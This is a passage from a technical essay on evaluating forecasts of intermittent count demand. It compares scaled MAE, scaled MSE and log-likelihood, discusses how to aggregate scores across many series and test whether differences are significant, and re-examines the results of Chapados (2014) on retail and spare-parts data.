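Large errors can dominate the result even when the scaling factor is reasonable. Suppose a test of the slow item covers 60 months, of which 59 are typical and one has an order for 24 units. For a forecast of 0.3, the month with the large order accounts for 97% of the total squared error and about 47% of the total absolute error. It also raises the average test count to 0.70, so a forecast of 1 unit, more than three times the usual demand, scores slightly better than 0.3 on the scaled MSE. The forecast of 0.3 still scores better on the scaled MAE because most months have no orders.

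The absolute error ranks these two forecasts more sensibly if the order was a recording error. But if such orders do arrive every few years, they are part of average demand, and a measure that ignores their size leaves out much of what the shop sells.

Squared error also penalises rounding. Rounding a mean of 0.3 down to 0 moves the forecast away from the value that minimises expected squared error, even though a whole number looks like a more natural forecast of a count. In the M5 competition, which used Walmart sales, the second-placed accuracy entry contained only whole numbers. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, notes that this entry had a lower MSE than a simple exponential smoothing benchmark on only 6.7% of series, compared with 58.5% for the winning entry.

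### Is the MASE suitable for intermittent demand?

Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, argues that the MASE is the better choice for intermittent demand and should be the standard for comparisons across series, because traditional measures can be infinite or undefined when counts are zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* illustrates this with three ordinary series on which the MASE was the only measure compared that still worked. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) adds that the MASE fits the usual statistical tests of whether two forecasters are equally accurate, while various alternatives do not.

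Kolassa takes the opposite view and calls the MASE and other rescaled absolute errors "inherently unsuitable for count data". Kolassa's conference slides use the example of three Poisson series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. A forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error for all three, even though the last item sells twelve times as fast as the first. Doszyń (2020), in *Biasedness of Forecasts Errors for Intermittent Demand Data*, likewise objects that the MASE can rank very low or zero forecasts best.

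Hyndman is right that the denominator of the scaled absolute error stays positive unless the history is constant, and Kolassa is right that its numerator favours the median. The RMSSE's denominator also stays positive unless the history is constant, but its numerator favours the mean, so avoiding division by zero is no reason to prefer absolute errors. For slow-selling items, Kolassa's objection seems decisive if the forecast is supposed to represent average demand.

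Absolute error can suit some counts, so "inherently unsuitable" goes too far as a general claim. A Poisson distribution with mean 100 also has a median of 100, and for a product with counts like that, absolute error has the advantage of being less sensitive to outliers. It causes problems when counts are skewed, which affects many firms because absolute error is popular in business. In a 2007 survey cited by Gneiting, 36% of respondents used absolute error and 9% used squared error.

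### Reporting bias as well

Kolassa recommends that people who have to report the MASE or a similar measure also report bias. The usual measure of bias is the mean error. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines it so that a negative value means the forecasts were too low on average. On the slow item, the zero forecast has an expected mean error of −0.3 because it misses all of the demand. Over 12 months, chance alone gives the mean error a standard deviation of about 0.16, so one series provides only moderate evidence of bias, but a hundred such series would leave little doubt.

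Kourentzes (2014), in *On Intermittent Demand Model Optimisation and Selection*, describes another option, Periods in Stock, which accumulates the errors. It treats the forecast as the quantity a store receives each period and the actual demand as the quantity it supplies, then adds up the stock left at the end of every period, counting shortages as negative. On the slow item, forecasting the true mean gives an expected total of 0 after 12 months. The zero forecast is short by an average of 0.3 units after one month, 0.6 after two and so on, for an expected total of −23.4. Kourentzes warns that even this measure can favour the zero forecast when demand is very intermittent.

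Measuring bias shows the problem with the zero forecast but doesn't determine which forecast ranks higher, because the judge still has to weigh a scaled MAE of 0.67 with a large bias against a scaled MAE of 1.00 with none. Bias alone can't replace the scaled error, since a forecaster who alternates between 0 and 0.6 has no bias on the slow item but is wrong every month. An analyst who asks for medians shouldn't count their bias as a fault, because the median of a skewed distribution normally differs from its mean.

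### Matching the forecast to the measure

A more thorough answer, which Gneiting recommends, is to choose either the error measure or the feature to report in advance. If the organiser announces the measure, each forecaster reports the number with the lowest expected error. If the organiser asks for a feature such as the mean, the measure must be one whose expected error is lowest when the forecaster reports that feature. Kolassa makes the same point in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on an earlier forecasting competition.

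Forecasters with a full predictive distribution can do this with almost no extra work. They report its mean for the scaled MSE and its median for the scaled MAE, as Damato and colleagues did with the spare parts. On the slow item, a forecaster who knows the process then scores 1.00 on the scaled MSE and 0.67 on the scaled MAE, the best possible on each measure.

Matching stops the zero forecast from beating better-informed forecasters, but on the slow item it still ties with them at 0.67. The scaled MAE can't distinguish a forecaster who knows the item's distribution from one who predicts zero for everything. So on items that sell in fewer than half of all periods, it mostly measures whether a forecaster has noticed that the items usually don't sell.

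Medians also cause a problem when a firm adds forecasts together. If ten shops each sell the slow item, every shop's median is 0, so the medians sum to 0. A warehouse that relied on that sum would order nothing, although total demand is Poisson with a mean and median of 3. The mean of total demand always equals the sum of the shops' means. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* therefore recommends squared error wherever shop forecasts have to add up to the regional forecast, unless the predictive distributions are symmetric, as they are not for low counts.

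### Measuring the distance to the mean

Prestwich and colleagues propose changing the measure instead, comparing the forecast f with the mean μ of the process that generates demand rather than with the count that occurred. Their mean-based MAE averages |μ − f|, which is zero when the forecast equals the mean. It doesn't divide by individual counts, and it doesn't reward a forecast of zero just because sales were zero.

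To test this, they assumed that a good measure should rank a variant of Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and the zero forecast last. Croston's method separately smooths the sizes of non-zero demands and the gaps between them, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap. The table shows results for simulated demand that was almost always 0 or 1, with a sale in 20% of periods.

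| Measure | Croston variant | Exponential smoothing | Zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.318 | 0.321 | 0.201 |
| Mean-based MAE | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.201 |
| MSE | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| Mean-based MSE | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.041 |

The zero forecast ranks first on the ordinary MAE and last on the other three measures. For every method, the MSE exceeds its mean-based version by about 0.16, the variance of demand. When counts are independent, the two squared measures therefore rank methods identically on average, and using the mean-based one only removes noise.

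The MSE and the mean-based MSE disagreed when Prestwich and colleagues made sales come in streaks, with a 30% chance each period of switching between selling and not selling. Exponential smoothing then had a lower MSE than the Croston variant, 0.245 against 0.264, but a higher mean-based MSE, 0.028 against 0.013. The MSE looks right here, though Prestwich and colleagues count this result against it. The chance of a sale is 0.7 after a sale and 0.3 after an empty period. A forecaster who uses this has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for one who always says 0.5. The mean-based MSE compares both forecasts with the overall mean of 0.5, so it treats the constant forecast as perfect and penalises the better one.

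With real data, the mean is also unknown. Prestwich and colleagues used 24 months of demand for 8,727 spare parts, with the first year to initialize each method and the second to test it. At first, the mean-based measures often ranked exponential smoothing above the Croston variant. They attributed this to changes in demand between the two years and dropped every part whose mean had risen or fallen by more than a factor of three, which left 2,202. On these parts, the zero forecast had the lowest relative MAE (0.623, against 0.971 for the best Croston variant) but the highest error on the mean-based version (0.722, against 0.118).

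The second result is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. The paper estimated the true mean in two ways, and these figures use the average of all 24 months. Half of those months also supplied the starting values for the Croston variant and exponential smoothing, so a method that barely moved from its first-year average had an advantage. Mean-based measures are useful in simulations, where the analyst knows the mean. For real series, the scaled MSE also rewards forecasting the mean, without requiring an estimate of it.

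## How should scores from many series be combined?

A firm with thousands of products gets thousands of scores for each forecaster and usually wants a single ranking. It can average the scores, pool the errors, compare medians or count the products on which each forecaster scores best. These methods can rank the forecasters differently even when the error measure is the same.

Suppose forecasters A and B and a benchmark method each predict three items. The table gives their mean absolute errors on the test data.

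| Item | Benchmark | A | B | A / benchmark | B / benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 40 | 48 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Six common summaries of these errors split four to two:

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 0.90 | 0.87 | B |
| Ratio of the summed errors | 1.04 | 1.13 | A |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 0.67 | 0.81 | A |
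| Median ratio | 1.0 | 0.9 | B |
| Mean rank | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| Win rate | 67% | 33% | A |

The mean of the ratios works like an average scaled MAE, with the benchmark's error as the scaling factor. The ratio of sums depends mostly on the fast item, which accounts for 90% of the benchmark's total error. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three ratios, so it depends on how many times larger one forecast's error is than the other's on each item. B's error is 4.5 times A's on the slow item, which outweighs the medium item, where A's error is three times B's. The median uses only the middle ratio. Mean rank and win rate use only the order of the errors.

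"Win rate" has two meanings. Corani and colleagues use it for the share of series on which a forecaster comes first. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses it for the chance that a forecaster beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, counting a tie as half a win. For M forecasters, this second win rate equals (M − mean rank)/(M − 1), so it always gives the same ranking as the mean rank.

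Both the mean rank and this second win rate depend on which other forecasters are included. Suppose forecasters C and D join, with errors between 2 and 6 on the medium item and larger errors than A and B on the other two. A's mean rank is now 2.0 and B's is 1.67, so B overtakes A although neither changed a forecast. A still comes first most often. Shchur and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also publish a skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios of a forecaster's errors to those of a fixed baseline.

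### The mean NLL is already a geometric mean

For N forecasts that gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the counts that occurred,

e^(−mean NLL) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza* interprets its scores as the geometric mean of the probabilities given to what happened. On the slow item with Poisson demand averaging 0.3, the true distribution has an expected NLL of 0.69, or a geometric mean probability of 0.50. The zero forecast's geometric mean is 0 as soon as one unit sells. The linear score is the arithmetic mean of the same probabilities, so the zero forecast wins on it.

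If we divide every probability by the one a benchmark gave, all forecasters' geometric means change by the same factor, so the benchmark can't affect the ranking. The mean NLL therefore ranks forecasters as a geometric mean of ratios would, and it is also an ordinary mean of a proper score. With scaled errors, an analyst has to choose between these two kinds of average.

### The case for the geometric mean

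Davydenko and Fildes show that the MASE of a collection is an arithmetic mean of each series' ratio of forecast error to naive benchmark error, weighted by the number of test points. If a forecast's error is half the benchmark's on one series and double it on another, the average is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, and the benchmark appears better. They regard the two changes as equal and opposite, so they consider this a bias towards the benchmark; the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1.

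In the three-item example, A's errors divided by B's have an arithmetic mean of 1.35, and B's divided by A's have a mean of 2.01. Each forecaster therefore looks worse when the other is the benchmark. The geometric means, 0.82 and 1.22, are reciprocals, so they favour A whichever forecaster is the benchmark. *How not to lie with statistics*, a 1986 article on computer benchmarks, recommended the geometric mean for summarising such normalised results.

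Their other complaint is that small denominators can dominate an arithmetic mean. If 999 series have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 276, the arithmetic mean is 1.28 and the geometric mean is 1.006. Davydenko and Fildes therefore propose the average relative MAE:

AvgRelMAE = exp[ (Σ nᵢ · ln rᵢ) / (Σ nᵢ) ]

Here nᵢ is the number of test points in series i, and rᵢ is the forecast's MAE divided by the benchmark's MAE on the same test points.

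They applied it to 412 products whose managers had adjusted the statistical forecasts by hand, and found that the adjustments reduced the error by 10%. Other measures gave conflicting results. The adjustments raised the trimmed mean absolute percentage error from 34.5% to 37.2% but lowered the median percentage error from 25% to 20%. The average ratio of MAE to mean demand rose slightly on the full data but fell once they trimmed 5% of it. The MASE fell from 0.96 to 0.90, in agreement with their own measure, so these data are stronger evidence against percentage errors than against the MASE.

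Whether the arithmetic mean of 1.25 is biased depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. If the benchmark misses by one unit on each of two series and the forecast misses by 0.5 and 2, the forecast's total error is 25% higher. The geometric mean is the right choice only for someone who thinks halving an error helps as much as doubling it hurts.

Intermittent series cause a more practical problem. Davydenko and Fildes call their measure suitable for intermittent demand as long as every MAE is above zero, a condition the zero forecast fails whenever nothing sells in the test. One such series gives it a geometric mean of zero, a perfect score, however large its errors on the others. For the slow item, 17% of six-month tests have no sales. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. With that lower limit, these empty tests would make the zero forecast's geometric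 mean 0.47 times what it would be if the ratios on those series were 1. A lower limit of 0.001 would make the factor 0.32, so the result would depend partly on an arbitrary setting. Shchur and colleagues' own benchmark is less affected because they average the errors of all series in a task before taking each ratio.

### Short tests and skewed scores

Corani and colleagues object to geometric means, medians and ranks for a different reason. A proper score gives the true distribution the best expected score, and only the mean score estimates that expectation. This guarantee still holds if each series' score is multiplied by a positive weight chosen before the test, so scores scaled this way can be averaged. It doesn't hold for ranks or for a ratio of two averages.

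To demonstrate this, they drew 100,000 test sets from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They compared two forecasts, the true distribution and one that was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The table shows their results for the quantile score at the 99% level. This score is 1.98 times the distance between the outcome and the forecast quantile when the outcome is higher, and 0.02 times that distance when it is lower. In the last column, a value below 1 favours the narrow forecast.

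| Test points per series | Mean rank (true / narrow) | Median score (true / narrow) | Geometric mean of narrow / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 / 1.09 | 0.047 / 0.042 | 0.934 |
| 28 | 1.58 / 1.42 | 0.048 / 0.045 | 1.024 |
| 100 | 1.37 / 1.63 | 0.050 / 0.054 | 1.061 |

The true distribution had the better mean score at every length, by 0.05 to 0.06. With four test points, all three alternatives gave the wrong forecast the better score.

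The true 99% quantile is 2.33, and the narrow forecast puts it at 1.98. The narrow forecast scores better by 0.007 when the outcome is below 1.98, and worse by 0.69, or 99 times as much, when it is above 2.33. It scores better on about 97.6% of outcomes, and therefore on all four outcomes in 0.976⁴ = 91% of test sets, which gives the true distribution its mean rank of 1.91. The rare large losses skew the score differences so much that the narrow forecast is better by the median difference and the true distribution is better by the mean.

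Adding more series doesn't fix this, because it makes the mean rank more likely to favour the wrong forecast. Longer tests reduce the problem, since more of them include a large loss. The problem is also smaller for less skewed scores. On the CRPS, which covers the whole distribution, the mean rank was right even with four test points (1.45 against 1.55), although the geometric mean still slightly favoured the narrow forecast, at 0.995. Davydenko and Fildes noticed a related bias in their measure when two methods' errors have differently shaped distributions. In their experiments, which used absolute errors, the bias became negligible with more than four errors per series.

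### Poisson against negative binomial on Walmart sales

Corani and colleagues then compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on the 30,490 product-level series of the M5 competition, using test periods of 1 to 28 days. They scaled the scores in three ways: by the in-sample error of the naive forecast, by the in-sample mean, and by the in-sample score of a forecast that repeats the distribution of past sales.

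At the 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles, the negative binomial had the best mean scaled score for every test length and every scaling factor. At 97.5%, the Poisson had the best mean rank on short tests and the negative binomial had the best on longer ones. At 99.5%, the Poisson had the best mean rank even when the test used all 28 days. On the CRPS, the negative binomial was best by both criteria throughout.

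Nobody knows the true distribution of Walmart sales, so the experiment can't prove which choice was right. Corani and colleagues assume it was the negative binomial, because earlier research supports it and the mean rank moves towards it as the test gets longer. A calculation with a known demand distribution makes their assumption plausible. Kolassa's two forecasts both have mean 0.4, but the 99.5% quantile is 3 for the Poisson and 7 for the negative binomial. The Poisson scores better whenever three or fewer units sell, which happens in 97% of periods if the negative binomial is true. It still scores better 85% of the time over six independent periods and 72% of the time over twelve, and falls below half only after 26.

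The agreement between scaling factors offers some reassurance, but it is limited because all three measure typical past sales or errors and none is the in-sample variance. Corani and colleagues recommend checking at least two scaling factors.

### Do the same problems affect the NLL and scaled MSE?

The experiments covered only quantile scores and the CRPS, but the argument about ranks and medians also applies to the NLL and the scaled MSE. Suppose a firm has 5,000 parts, each with Poisson demand averaging 0.05 units a month, and tests forecasts over 12 months. In that time, 55% of the parts have no sales. The zero forecast beats the true distribution on both measures for those parts and loses for the rest, so it has the better mean rank on both, 1.45 against 1.55. It also has the better median NLL, 0 against 0.05. Only the mean scores correctly rank the zero forecast as worse. Its mean NLL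 is infinite, and its expected scaled MSE is 1.05, against 1.00 for the true distribution.

The finding that the scaling factor hardly matters carries over less easily to squared errors, because they magnify differences between series. For the part that sold one unit in 24 months and then received an order for 24, forecasting 0.3 instead of the past mean of 0.042 lowers that month's scaled squared error by about 308. Averaged over 1,000 parts, that single order lowers the score by 0.31, which could easily decide the ranking. An analyst who uses the mean should therefore recalculate it without the few most influential series and report whether the winner changes. The median and the win rate are also useful, because a large gap between them and the mean suggests that a few series have extreme scores.

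The mean also suits point forecasts that have to add up across shops. For these, *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022) accepts only weighted sums of squared errors, or increasing functions of such sums. This includes the mean scaled MSE but excludes a geometric mean of ratios.

Recent benchmarks nevertheless often use ratios and ranks. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) follows Shchur and colleagues in reporting a skill score and an average win rate. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) reports the geometric mean of MASE ratios and the average rank. Such measures are less risky when each ratio summarises many forecasts, as in the latter benchmark, which first averages over all the test windows of a dataset.

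Ratios can also deal with missing forecasts. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) compared combined forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths that were not all available on the same dates. Scores tend to be lower when there are few cases, so a plain average would have favoured forecasts made mostly in quiet weeks. For each pair of combined forecasts, they instead took the ratio of the average scores on the dates both covered. They then took the geometric mean of each one's ratios against all the others.

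### Is the difference larger than chance?

Whatever the summary, one forecaster will almost always come out ahead, if only by luck. The usual check for a single series is the test that Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed. It works on the difference d_t between two forecasters' scores in each period:

DM = (mean of d_t) / (standard error of that mean)

If the forecasters are equally accurate, this statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution in a long test, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test works with many kinds of score, including the NLL and squared error, but the score differences must have a finite variance, so it can't be used if either forecast can score infinity. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* rejects percentage errors and errors relative to a random walk for a similar reason, since denominators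 near zero can make their variance infinite.

The standard error is difficult to estimate because successive differences are often correlated. For example, three-month-ahead forecasts made in January, February and March all miss a lasting change in demand that begins in April. If the correlation between differences is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day, the variance of a long average is about three times what it would be if the differences were independent. 28 days then contain roughly as much information as nine independent ones.

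Diebold and Mariano's test allows for such correlation, but the correlation is hard to estimate from a short test period. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that for forecasts several steps ahead, the estimated variance is often negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test gets worse at detecting a less accurate benchmark as the dependence grows, and beyond some point can't detect it at all.

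The series also depend on each other, since a holiday or a storm affects thousands of products on the same day. If the score differences of every pair of series have a correlation of 0.01, 30,490 series provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. A test that assumes independence makes the standard error about 17 times too small.

In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) developed tests that allow for such common shocks. They compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016, and found strong dependence between countries but little difference in accuracy between the two organisations' forecasts. They also distinguished equal accuracy on average from equal accuracy within each group of series. A retailer might need to test for equal accuracy within groups if one method does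 better on fast sellers and the other on slow ones, since these differences can cancel in the overall average.

Shchur and colleagues instead use a bootstrap. They randomly draw 100 tasks with replacement from their 100, recalculate the win rate and skill score for each pair of models, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. This suits a benchmark with tasks from unrelated fields. Products in one chain have common shocks, which redrawing individual products would ignore. If the test period is long enough, it would be safer to redraw whole weeks with all products together.

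In a large collection of series, a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter, even when the standard error is correct. Suppose two methods' scaled scores differ by 0.003 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across independent series. The same difference gives a test statistic of 0.15 with 100 series and 2.6 with 30,490. The commentary *Too Big to Fail* warns that p-values quickly approach zero in very large samples and can lend support to results of no practical significance. Corani and colleagues report that the Diebold-Mariano test tends to have this problem on large data sets, and they consider it unsolved.

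They suggest Bayesian tests with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences that the analyst decides in advance to treat as zero. A confidence interval can serve a similar purpose. In the example with 30,490 series, the 95% interval runs from 0.0008 to 0.0052. If the firm would change methods only for an improvement of at least 0.01, it can treat the two methods as equally good, even though the difference is statistically significant.

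## What happens when all three measures judge the same forecasts?

Chapados (2014) scored several forecasting methods with all three measures. On one of the three datasets, a different method scored best on each measure. The paper is too old to provide more than a little evidence about which method is best today, but its tables show how the measures behave on the same forecasts.

### The data and the methods

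The paper uses weekly sales of a bug spray (RAID), weekly sales of glue sticks (GLUE), and monthly demand for spare parts from a European IT firm (PARTS).

| | RAID | GLUE | PARTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 24 | 2,033 | 3,055 |
| Length of each series | 66 weeks | 79 weeks | 48 months |
| History for the first fit | 53 weeks | 65 weeks | 24 months |
| Average gap between periods with demand | 1.15 | 4.02 | 3.82 |
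| Average count in those periods | 6.31 | 1.53 | 23.73 |
| Most common pattern | smooth (57%) | intermittent (90%) | lumpy (67%) |

In this classification, demand is "smooth" if it is frequent and steady in size, "intermittent" if it is rare but steady in size, and "lumpy" if it is rare and highly variable in size.

Chapados refitted the models as each new observation arrived and scored forecasts at 12 horizons. At the shortest horizon, one period ahead, the scores are therefore based on at most 13 forecasts per series for RAID, 14 for GLUE and 24 for PARTS.

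The paper's own model is a negative binomial. The logarithm of its mean changes over time but tends to return to a long-run level. The model also allows for extra zeros and calendar effects. It can share information across related series, but in the main comparison Chapados fitted each series separately.

Chapados compared the model with Croston's method, exponential smoothing, and the damped negative binomial model of Snyder and colleagues. Croston's method and exponential smoothing give only a point forecast, so Chapados built both a normal and a Poisson predictive distribution around each one. The normal distribution used the variance of the method's errors on the fitting data.

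The table gives the results for forecasts one period ahead. MSE and MAE are the scaled versions, and the new model is the version without calendar effects.

| Method | RAID NLL | RAID MSE | RAID MAE | GLUE NLL | GLUE MSE | GLUE MAE | PARTS NLL | PARTS MSE | PARTS MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croston, normal | 2.408 | 0.879 | 0.900 | 1.238 | 1.126 | 1.029 | 68.28 | 132.39 | 1.982 |
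| Croston, Poisson | 2.457 | 0.879 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 1.126 | 1.029 | 14.53 | 132.39 | 1.982 |
| Exponential smoothing, normal | 2.284 | 0.708 | 0.824 | 1.241 | 1.123 | 0.997 | 69.07 | 132.50 | 1.879 |
| Exponential smoothing, Poisson | 2.312 | 0.708 | 0.824 | 0.871 | 1.123 | 0.997 | 14.17 | 132.50 | 1.879 |
| Snyder and colleagues | 2.285 | 0.749 | 0.836 | 0.872 | 1.122 | 0.982 | 8.80 | 132.51 | 1.833 |
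| New model | 2.251 | 0.677 | 0.811 | 0.830 | 1.112 | 0.975 | 4.21 | 132.48 | 1.866 |

On RAID and GLUE, the new model leads on all three measures, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. On GLUE, the worst scaled MSE is only about 1% above the best, while the worst NLL is 0.41 nats above the best. This NLL gap means that the best forecast assigned the observed counts about 1.5 times the probability per week that the worst did.

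### One point forecast with two spreads

The normal and Poisson versions of exponential smoothing have the same mean, so their scaled errors are identical on every dataset, but their NLLs differ. The normal version has the better NLL on RAID, at 2.284 against 2.312, and the Poisson version has the better NLL on GLUE, at 0.871 against 1.241.

On RAID, the reason is probably overdispersion. The published averages imply that a typical store sold about 5.5 units a week with a variance of roughly 18. A Poisson forecast with that mean is much too narrow, while the normal forecast takes its variance from past errors, so it can be wider. At this level of sales, the normal distribution's other faults matter less.

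On GLUE, a typical store sold 0.38 units a week and nothing in three weeks out of four, which suits a Poisson much better than a normal distribution. But part of the Poisson's advantage in NLL may come from scoring the normal forecast by its density, a choice the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose demand is negative binomial with a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.61, in line with the averages for GLUE. The expected NLL is then 0.86 for a Poisson forecast and 1.17 for a normal forecast scored by density, both close to the published figures. Scoring the same normal forecast by probability gives 0.98, which reduces the Poisson's lead from 0.31 nats to 0.13.

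The difference in NLL between the two versions also grows with the horizon. On RAID, the scaled MSE of exponential smoothing with either spread rises from 0.708 one week ahead to 1.047 eight weeks ahead. Over the same range, the normal version's advantage in NLL grows from 0.03 to 0.28 nats. A Poisson with a mean of 5.5 has a variance of only 5.5, so its NLL rises more for the same increase in error.

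### Three winners on spare parts

On PARTS, Croston's method has the best scaled MSE (132.39), the model of Snyder and colleagues has the best scaled MAE (1.833), and the new model has the best NLL (4.21, against 8.80 for the runner-up). In the text, Chapados describes Croston's narrow win as the only exception to a consistent pattern and does not mention the Snyder model's win on scaled MAE.

The measures also disagree on RAID, though to a smaller degree. Chapados fitted the new model with both a fast approximation and a slower simulation method. For forecasts one week ahead with calendar effects included, the approximation has the better NLL (2.228 against 2.231), but the simulation has the better scaled MSE (0.634 against 0.656) and scaled MAE (0.796 against 0.800).

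The two scaled errors rank the methods in nearly opposite orders on PARTS. Croston's method is first on scaled MSE and last on scaled MAE, and the model of Snyder and colleagues is the opposite. We would expect this if Croston's forecasts were the highest and those of Snyder and colleagues the lowest. A higher forecast is a little further off in every empty month, which raises the absolute error, but it is slightly closer to the rare huge orders that dominate the squared error. Croston's method does tend to forecast too high, because it divides by an estimated gap between demands, and errors in that estimate raise the ratio on average.

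Chapados attributes Croston's win to the large share of lumpy series, whose demand is hard to predict. That can explain why the methods' scores are so close together, but not why they are all about 132. If demand were merely unpredictable, past demand would vary as much as future demand, and a forecast of the mean would score near 1.

The small denominators discussed earlier are a more likely cause of the high level. The paper doesn't report scores for individual series, so this is an inference, but three features of the results fit it:

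- The scaled MAE is below 2. If test errors were generally large compared with past variation, a scaled MSE of 132 would go with a scaled MAE of around 10, so a few series probably produce most of the squared error.
- The normal forecasts have NLLs of 68 and 69, close to half the scaled MSE. The score of a normal forecast contains half the squared error divided by the forecast's variance. If a part's history has almost no variation, that variance is tiny too, and a large order inflates both measures.
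- Four months ahead, the scaled MSE of every method rises by almost the same amount, between 17.92 and 17.97. A 24-month test has room for 24 forecasts one month ahead but only 21 forecasts four months ahead. The same few huge errors averaged over fewer forecasts would raise 132.4 to about 151, and the published values are between 150.3 and 150.5.

If this is right, Croston's win means very little. If the score comes from seven parts that each had one sale in 24 months and a later order for 240 units, raising their forecasts by a tenth of a unit would lower the average scaled MSE by 0.11. The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.12.

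Lumpy demand explains much of the Poisson forecasts' NLLs of about 14. Suppose a part receives an order for 24 units every fourth month on average, and nothing in between. A Poisson forecast with the correct mean of 6 scores 6.0 nats in an empty month and 17.8 in a month with an order, for an average of about 9. The score is high because the Poisson can't represent this kind of demand, not because of a small denominator. The negative binomial models, which can represent it, have the two lowest NLLs.

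### Looking further ahead

The disagreement on PARTS gets worse at longer horizons.

| Months ahead | NLL, Snyder and colleagues | NLL, new model | Scaled MAE, Snyder and colleagues | Scaled MAE, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.80 | 4.21 | 1.833 | 1.866 |
| 4 | 19.48 | 4.51 | 2.063 | 2.097 |
| 8 | 38.24 | 4.91 | 2.180 | 2.217 |

The model of Snyder and colleagues has the best scaled MAE at all three horizons. Its scaled MAE rises by 19% between one and eight months ahead, the same increase as the new model's, but its NLL more than quadruples. At eight months, its NLL is worse than the 16.76 and 18.49 of the two Poisson forecasts.

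Chapados doesn't explain the increase. The spread or the tail of the distribution must be wrong, since the point forecasts are still as accurate as any other method's. A firm that chose a method by scaled MAE would pick this one at every horizon, without learning that its probabilities had become unusable for setting stock levels eight months ahead.

### What does a scale from four observations mean?

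In another experiment, Chapados hid all but the last four weeks of history before the forecasts began for 20 RAID stores, and kept the full history for the other four. One version of the new model treated every store separately. The other combined information from all 24, so it could use a seasonal pattern from the four stores with full histories to forecast the other 20.

| | NLL | Scaled MSE | Scaled MAE |
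|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 79.04 | 7.69 | 2.13 |
| Shared model | 72.77 | 4.13 | 1.75 |

Sharing scores better on all three measures, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing. The size of the gain is harder to judge, because it is 46% on scaled MSE but 18% on scaled MAE, and both figures depend on scaling factors that probably came from just four numbers.

A variance estimated from four observations is often far too small, and dividing by it inflates the score. If weekly sales were independent and normally distributed, even a forecast of the true mean would have an expected scaled MSE of 4, instead of the usual 1. Forecasting the average of the four observed weeks would have an expected score of 5. So the shared model's score of 4.13 doesn't show that the model forecast badly, and that score isn't comparable with the 0.656 it got on RAID with full histories.

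The four weeks also determine how much each store affects the average score. If a store sold 5, 5, 5 and 6 units, its variance is 0.19, and a later error of 5 units has a scaled squared error of 133. If it sold 2, 4, 5 and 9, the variance is 6.5 and the same error scores 3.8. The first store has 35 times the influence of the second only because its sales varied less in those four weeks. With 20 stores, one or two like the first could account for much of the average.

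The NLLs in this table are more than 30 times as high as in the main RAID results, although the measure is labeled "normalized" in both tables. The paper doesn't specify whether 79.04 and 72.77 are averages per week or totals over 12 weeks. If they are averages, the shared model gave the observed sales over 500 times the probability that the other model did each week. If they are totals, the ratio is about 1.7 per week.

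### What the paper leaves out

Chapados doesn't state whether the scaling factors stayed fixed or changed at each refit, which matters for any part that received more than one large order during the test. The results also depend on how the scores were averaged over series, which Chapados doesn't explain. Chapados probably averaged a separate ratio for each series, since dividing total squared error by total variance would be unlikely to give 132.

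It also doesn't specify whether the point forecast was the mean or the median. The GLUE results suggest that Chapados used the mean for both scaled errors. Sales were zero in about 75% of weeks, so the median for most stores was zero, and a forecast of zero has a scaled MAE of about 1/(2 × 0.75) = 0.67, which is lower than the best published score of 0.975.

The zero forecast would therefore probably have beaten every method in the GLUE comparison on scaled MAE by a wide margin, but its NLL would have been infinite. Chapados didn't include it, so the three measures appear to agree more on GLUE than they really do.

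The tables have no standard errors. Some differences on RAID are as small as 0.003 nats and are based on at most 312 forecasts, from stores that share the same seasons and probably the same promotions.

### Do later studies find the same disagreements?

Few later studies report a likelihood and both kinds of error on the same counts, but several report two of the three. Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, simulated bookings on 400 quiet airline routes. In each of 30 runs, every method used 14 days of history to forecast the next 28. The table shows the results for an average rate of 0.15 bookings per unit of exposure (here, roughly one flight). The MAE is unscaled.

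| Method | NLL | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every route | 0.585 | 0.362 |
| Separate rate for each route | 0.731 | 0.304 |
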